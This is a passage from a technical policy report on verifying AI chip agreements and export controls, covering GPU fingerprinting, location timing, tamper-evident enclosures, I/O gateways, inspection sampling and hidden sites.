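If the operator is honest, an inspector could avoid most of this confusion by comparing each GPU only with its own record. But a dishonest operator could search for a lookalike. At the same rate, an operator with 10,000 other GPUs would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that could pass for a particular GPU. Using several seeds would help, unless GPUs that look alike with one seed also look alike with others.

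Tee and Happel want to use the response time to limit how far away the GPU can be. This is difficult when the program takes 2.9 seconds. If the running time is uncertain by 1%, a GPU can hide 29 milliseconds of travel time:

0.029 s × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

This calculation uses the speed of light in optical fiber. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so an operator could move a GPU from Malaysia to southern China without exceeding the allowance. To limit undetected moves to 100 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%. The operator might also gain time by running the GPU at a higher clock speed or rewriting the program to finish sooner, as Tee and Happel acknowledge.

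A program that took 29 milliseconds would reduce the allowance for the same 1% uncertainty to 29 km. But it could run only about a hundredth as many races, so its fingerprint would probably be less reliable.

### Maps of delays inside rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a different method, for a customer who rents a GPU and suspects the provider of supplying the wrong one. The customer needs no special permissions and no cooperation from NVIDIA. A program measures how long each block takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory while the other blocks wait. This produces a table of delays, which depend on where the blocks and the memory are on the chip.

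The program summarizes the measurements in a small file called a topology certificate, along with network timings and hashes of the code and settings. Someone else can check the calculations later without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. They ran an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and measured its delays about once a minute. A block's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average. Every later map of these delays had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. This is good evidence that heavy use does not disturb the map, at least for a few hours on one GPU.

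The evidence that the map identifies an individual GPU is much weaker. Software matched the delay profiles of single blocks to the right GPU 100% of the time, but the two GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 blocks and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. A verifier could have told them apart by counting blocks. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that GPUs of the same model differ.

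The method looks more useful for checking the model. By reading from across the GPU's main memory, the program found a different pattern in each of three generations:

| GPU | Blocks | How the blocks divide | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No division | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, which explains its two groups. A provider who rented out a V100 as a B200 could change the name the software displays, but would also have to fake the delays. The same test could help an inspector who suspects someone has relabeled a GPU.

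To check the location of the B200's server, Alpay and Alpay timed connections to it from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. After they discarded one impossible reading, timings from the other 168 devices placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center, and they ruled out all 11 false locations tested. For the V100, the distance was 270 km. In an earlier trial, with a server in Bulgaria and fewer measuring devices, they ruled out nine of 11 false locations but could not exclude Reykjavik by timing alone.

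These limits assume that signals travel no faster than light in fiber. The nearest device's reading put the B200's server within 79 km, or within about 118 km without that assumption.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay, because a substitute GPU at the claimed location would have the wrong map. That is true if the substitute has to supply its own map. But the network test times the server's reply, not the GPU's, so a server at the claimed location could answer the timing messages itself and get the map from the genuine GPU in another country. Hashing both results into one certificate makes later changes detectable but does not show that both results came from the same place.

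The map also stays the same from one check to the next, so a provider who has recorded it could submit it again after moving the GPU. Hashing the program's code does not prevent this, because anyone can calculate the hash without running the program. Alpay and Alpay say that their guarantees are weaker than those of attestation and that the certificate is not tamper-proof.

### Aging, imitation and enrollment

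Six hours of stability is not enough for an inspector who returns after a year. By then the operator may have switched the GPU off, moved it to another rack or run it at a different temperature, and will probably have updated its software. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for the changes. Someone would have to follow a large group of GPUs of one model for a year or more, including restarts and repairs, to find out whether either method works.

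Testing whether the fingerprints can be imitated requires a different test, in which people try to cheat. The method is secure only if nobody can calculate the right fingerprint in time without the GPU. Tee and Happel did not try to simulate one, and they say it would probably take several rounds of attack and improvement to establish security. Chips with arbiter PUFs also seemed unpredictable until software trained on a few thousand responses could imitate them. At 2.9 seconds per run, a holder could collect nearly 30,000 fingerprints a day from one GPU.

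The stable delay maps give some reason to worry that an attacker could imitate a GPU. Alpay and Alpay's map of the RTX 5090 contains 5,440 numbers, one for each combination of 170 blocks and 32 measuring points. If fixed delays like these decide most of the races, a few thousand numbers might be enough to predict the results. Nobody has shown that this works, and noise or interactions between blocks could make it much harder. But Tee and Happel developed their program largely by trial and error, without understanding in detail what happens inside the chip, so there is little theory to show that imitation would be difficult.

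One proposal is to develop many fingerprinting programs and keep some secret, so that a holder who can imitate the results of the known programs cannot prepare for the secret ones. The verifier would still have to run each secret program on every GPU before selling it, and keep the program and its results secret until needed.

Enrollment also takes time. If the verifier uses a new seed every day for five years and enrolls each seed with eight runs, as in the test, each GPU will need about 12 hours of measurements before it leaves the factory. For monthly checks, 23 minutes would be enough.

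GPUs already in data centers can no longer be enrolled at the factory, so an inspector would have to enroll them on site, through the holder's servers and network. Checking each GPU's attestation at the same time would help establish which GPU the inspector was measuring. But if the holder had already copied the keys or was relaying the answers, the inspector could still enroll the wrong GPU.

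## Proposals for tags, seals and enclosures on AI accelerators

An inspector could rely less on a GPU's existing key or timing if the GPU itself were physically protected. Several groups have proposed tags, seals or enclosures that manufacturers would build into AI accelerators or inspectors would add later, but most are still designs.

### What the protection is for

The proposals serve two purposes, enforcing export controls and checking agreements between states.

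Under export controls, the verifier is the government that restricts the sales, and the chip's maker can usually help. NVIDIA, for example, could record a chip's identity and seal the chip before shipping it. Those likely to cheat are smugglers and buyers who resell chips. The verifier mainly wants to know whether each chip is still with its buyer in a permitted country.

An agreement between states to limit AI development would require more, because inspectors would need to know which chips exist and whether anyone has altered them. An altered chip could produce false records of its work. The holder in this case is a government with its own laboratories. It also has reason to distrust the protection, since a foreign device attached to its best computers might be used to spy on them or switch them off.

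### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can inspect all the data and instructions going in or out. It can then sign claims about the chip's work. For example, it could certify that a training run used fewer than a set number of operations without revealing the model or the data.

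The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking the AI chip from running if the owner has not installed an approved update in the past three months. The owner alone could set the rules, or they could require approval from a group of states. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source to reassure every party that the device has no hidden functions.

All of this depends on the enclosure, because someone who opened it unnoticed could feed the guarantee processor false data or copy its signing key. The enclosure should erase the key when it detects tampering, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip. Separate circuits would do this, so that nobody could trigger them remotely through the guarantee processor.

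### Leaving evidence or disabling the chip

Petrie and Aarne explain that the choice between a tamper-evident and a tamper-responsive enclosure depends on what the parties have promised. A tamper-evident enclosure can be enough for checking what chips did in the past, because an inspector who finds it broken knows not to trust the chip's records. It would probably be quicker to build than a tamper-responsive one, since it needs no self-destruct mechanism and perhaps no battery.

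Evidence of tampering does not stop a holder who no longer cares about getting caught. A government that withdrew from an agreement could open every enclosure and use the chips as it liked. A promise about future use is credible only if the enclosure disables the chip before the holder can get around the rules.

A PUF in the enclosure wall is an intermediate option. As with the foil covers described earlier, the device loses its signing key if someone opens the wall. The chip would also stop working if it needed that key to unlock something essential, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a holder might need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Generating the key may also take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds, so a good enclosure might need both a PUF and an active sensor.

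Capacitors that charge during normal operation could disable a chip by releasing a destructive surge, and engineers could add them to existing designs fairly easily. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could also disable a chip if spread throughout it, but the manufacturer would have to include them from the start.

### How much to enclose

The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a whole rack:

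| Inside the enclosure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | An attacker probably needs advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam | Data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| One accelerator board | The memory can be inside too | The enclosure has to fit each product closely |
| A server tray | Standard dimensions make it easier to use one design for several products | One breach exposes several accelerators |
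| A rack | It depends least on the design of the accelerators | Dozens of accelerators share one wall, and some will need repair |

Larger enclosures are probably faster to develop, according to Petrie and Aarne, because they don't have to fit so closely around a particular accelerator. But a larger surface also leaves more room for flaws.

Heat makes small enclosures difficult. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so eight of them produce 9.6 kilowatts. The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooler, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is:

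temperature difference = heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

Take a plastic film 0.25 mm thick, about the same as the foil covers, on a chip surface of 16 square centimeters. Plastic typically conducts about 0.2 watts per meter per degree, which gives:

1,200 × 0.00025 / (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 940 °C

No chip would survive that, so a foil of this kind would have to go around the cooler as well. The enclosure must then let the heat out. Air cooling requires openings, which an attacker could also use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio waves to monitor the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could stay inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

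Repairs make large enclosures difficult, because nobody should open an enclosure after it is closed, for security. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, independently of the others, an enclosure with eight would have about a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year. For NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, the chance would be about 98%.

The owner could instead install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside. That is easier in an NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

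The protection also has to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong political support.

Even if engineers meet all these requirements, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today. They say it is hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost to break. This cost matters because a state could open thousands of enclosures cheaply if most of the expense is one-time research. If each enclosure instead takes weeks of skilled work, large-scale cheating would be slow and would involve many people who might reveal it.

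### Prototypes and tests

The foil and radio tests described earlier used small covers, a server and a desktop computer, not AI accelerators running at full power. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites its work in connection with both tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips. Preventing even nanometer-sized changes to a chip is the company's goal for these enclosures rather than a test result.

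Sencan (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported testing small explosive charges as a way to destroy GPUs in response to tampering. The GPUs included NVIDIA's P100, an older data-center model. Of eight arrangements, three left the chip intact or gave an unclear result, and several others shattered or pulverized it.

The evidence does not support Sencan's claim that the method is suitable for immediate deployment. The report lists only one outcome for each arrangement, which is too few to estimate how often the successful ones would fail. The tests also did not include a tamper sensor. A false alarm would destroy an expensive accelerator and could endanger anyone handling it. Sencan acknowledges that a practical version would need containment, permits and trained staff.

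### How soon, and how secure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how long it would take to design and introduce various measures:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1 to 3 years |
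| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| flexHEG | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

"Tamper-proof" here means that tampering destroys the chip's capabilities, so these chips are tamper-responsive. A "high" rating means the researchers knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is still needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year.

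The estimates date from November 2024 and are the researchers' own, not the institute's. The researchers had low confidence in most of them and called their assumptions very optimistic. They assumed worldwide political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. The ranges are therefore estimates of how long the work would take if governments made it a priority, not forecasts of when the technology will arrive.

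*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, is more skeptical of security features inside AI chips. It draws on interviews with 18 experts, some of whom said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Companies also have to trade security against chip performance and a quick release. According to the paper, without a major effort, these features will probably have unfixable flaws that a chip's holder can exploit. If flawed chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

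The paper's alternative is to check the chips from outside. Network taps would record data passing between them, and sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Trusted computers would then compare these records with what the holder declared. Taps and sensors can be much simpler than an accelerator, their makers can put security first, and inspectors can attach them to chips already in use. Three further layers of checking rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

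The taps and sensors in this approach would also need tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would regularly examine a random sample of them. Precise checks might require a device for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions. Even then, inferring a chip's work from its power use leaves room for error, so a holder might hide a small amount of computing.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that protection for AI chips should aim for tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, and does not have to be perfect. Against companies and well-funded criminal or other private groups, Ansari argues, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state could break into individual chips with laboratory equipment, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them, so protection against states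 mainly has to leave traces that inspectors can find.

That argument is stronger for large-scale cheating than for small-scale cheating. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, a cheater who altered 1% would have to alter 100. A laboratory that needed a week for each would take about two years with one set of equipment, but only ten weeks with ten sets. The argument also assumes that inspectors would notice the traces, and the Los Alamos results for ordinary seals give little reason for confidence that they would.

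### Guarding the site as well

In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with unguarded hardware. The proposed system therefore requires a guarded data center, where cameras, sensors or guards would monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters, and every device they touch. Seals and PUFs could help, but the system would never rely on them alone. Neither side would trust a chip that the other had made, even after inspecting it.

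One possible component of such a system is the gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later choose a hash and require the holder to submit the original data to a secure facility. If the submitted data does not produce the same hash, it is not the data that passed through the cable.

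This arrangement reduces the inspector's need to identify each accelerator, because the results of any secret work would still have to leave through the gateway. Seals would matter most on the gateway and its cables, which are far fewer than the accelerators inside.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a holder could still get tens of megabits per second past the gateway by hiding the data in the ordinary output of a large, busy cluster. Even 10 megabits per second is 108 gigabytes a day, enough to copy out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in about nine days. The design also depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave the building, and it does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere.

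Guards also shorten the time an enclosure has to resist attack. At an unguarded site, it has to withstand anything the holder can try in a year. If guards would notice someone working on a server, it only has to hold out until they arrive. An enclosure that takes a laboratory two days to open would be nearly useless at the unguarded site but very good at the guarded one.

### How many chips to check

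Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a random sample can reveal large-scale cheating. If each check is independent, the chance of finding at least one swapped chip is:

1 − (1 − share swapped × chance that a check detects a swap)ⁿ

Here n is the number of checks. Suppose that the holder has swapped 1% of the chips and a check always detects a swap. Then 299 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

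1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

If each check detects a swap only half the time, the inspector needs 598:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed to detect that 1% of chips have been swapped hardly depends on the size of the site. An inspector who never picks the same chip twice needs 294 checks at a site with 10,000 accelerators, and close to 299 at a much larger one. But 1% of a larger site is more chips. If swapping 100 out of 100,000 would be a serious violation, the inspector has to detect a share of 0.1%, which takes about 2,995 perfect checks.

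The inspector also has to select individual chips at random. If the holder has replaced whole servers, checking every chip in a server reveals no more than checking one. Accelerators often come eight to a server, so although it would be convenient to check all 304 chips in 38 servers, the chance of finding a swap would then be only about 32%. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to visit 299 servers, though checking one chip in each would be enough.

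Neither the holder nor the inspector should control which chips are selected. A holder could steer the inspector away from altered chips, and an inspector could choose servers that interest an intelligence agency. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to generate random numbers for their gateway, and the two sides could use the same method to choose serial numbers. Each side commits to a number before learning the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The inspector must then reach the selected chips before the holder can replace them.

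False alarms can make the result useless. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine chips, an honest site has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 299 checks. To reduce that chance to 5%, the check could wrongly reject only about 1 in 5,800 genuine chips.

Repeating a failed check helps if the cause was random noise, but not if the chip's tag has worn out. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. But if the parties dismissed every fault, a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction. The parties would need to find the common causes of false alarms before using the system, and agree on how to investigate the rest.

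### When one defeat works on every seal

The figure of 598 assumes that a check misses swaps for unrelated reasons, such as a blurred photograph here and a careless inspector there. Now suppose there is an even chance that the holder's laboratory has learned to defeat that type of seal. If it has, every check misses. If it hasn't, every check works. Each check still has a 50% chance of detecting a swap, but the chance that 598 checks find one is:

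0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁹⁸) ≈ 49.9%

Checking every chip at the site would raise this only to 50%.

Cankaya argues that sampling should deter a holder who wants to cheat in secret, because the inspector has to catch only one violation while the holder has to hide them all. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. But Cankaya acknowledges that a state can practice on replicas and use only attacks that have proved reliable. The inspector may think the seals have an even chance of working, but a holder who has practiced knows the odds much better and can wait until they are favorable.

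Cankaya replies that the attack would have to get past every layer of protection at once. Additional layers do help if they fail for different reasons. If an inspector added a second type of check that the holder also had an even chance of being able to defeat every time, the upper limit on the chance of detection would rise from 50% to 75%. That assumes the two chances are independent, which is doubtful when the same laboratory is working on both. Taking a few of the sampled seals apart in a laboratory could also reveal an attack that ordinary inspections miss.

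Ansari identifies a similar problem in the supply chain and considers it the more serious threat from states. Someone could insert a hidden flaw while designing, manufacturing or packaging a chip, and the whole production run would have it. Every chip would still match its record, so checking identities would not reveal the flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for verifying chips during design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

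### Chips already sold

New chips are easier to enroll than existing ones because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could enroll each chip there and track it to its data center.

Holders of chips already sold would have to declare them. Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, visit the sites, and attach a tag or seal to each chip or server. Doing this for one million accelerators, with eight in each server, would take about 63 person-years at an hour per server. An international agency could manage that, especially if small users were exempt, as the RAND paper suggests they could be.

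A harder problem is that someone may have altered a chip or copied its key before it was enrolled. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with chips from another source. They could also add an enclosure with a new key, which would make a stolen copy of the old key less useful.

The MIRI researchers estimate that a flexHEG enclosure for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips. Inspectors or technicians would need temporary physical access to every chip.

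Waiting for protected chips to replace the old ones would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the protection to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If work started in December 2026, unprotected chips would remain useful until some time between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

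These figures assume that the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. An agreement that slowed this growth would keep the old, unprotected chips useful for longer.

### Chips that are not on the list

Tags, seals and enclosures cannot reveal a chip that never received one. Even if all 299 checks succeed, they cover only the chips on the inspector's list. Fetter and Garwin's rule that any untagged item is a violation helps only if an inspector finds the item. An accelerator is much easier to hide than a missile because it can run in any building with enough power and cooling.

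Comparing the list with sales records is a good first step. If manufacturers sold 100,000 accelerators to a country's companies and only 97,000 are on the list, someone has to account for the other 3,000. The RAND paper proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so that holders cannot write off working chips as scrap. It is much harder to check chips that smugglers moved before anyone kept such records, like those in the Super Micro case.

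Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with the number of chips it declares. According to the MIRI researchers, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At a site with 10,000 of them, 100 extra chips would add 130 kilowatts to a total of 13 megawatts, an increase of 1%. Normal changes in workload could easily hide that increase, particularly if the site also runs older chips or ordinary servers.

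A separate secret site might not appear in any of these records. Satellites can spot large buildings and the heat they give off, but they can't easily distinguish an AI data center from other industrial buildings. A government could also avoid the public power grid, since the largest naval reactors could supply enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. The RAND paper suggests inspecting buildings for hidden rooms during construction, but inspectors would first have to know about the building. They would probably depend on intelligence agencies or someone who worked there to find an undeclared site.
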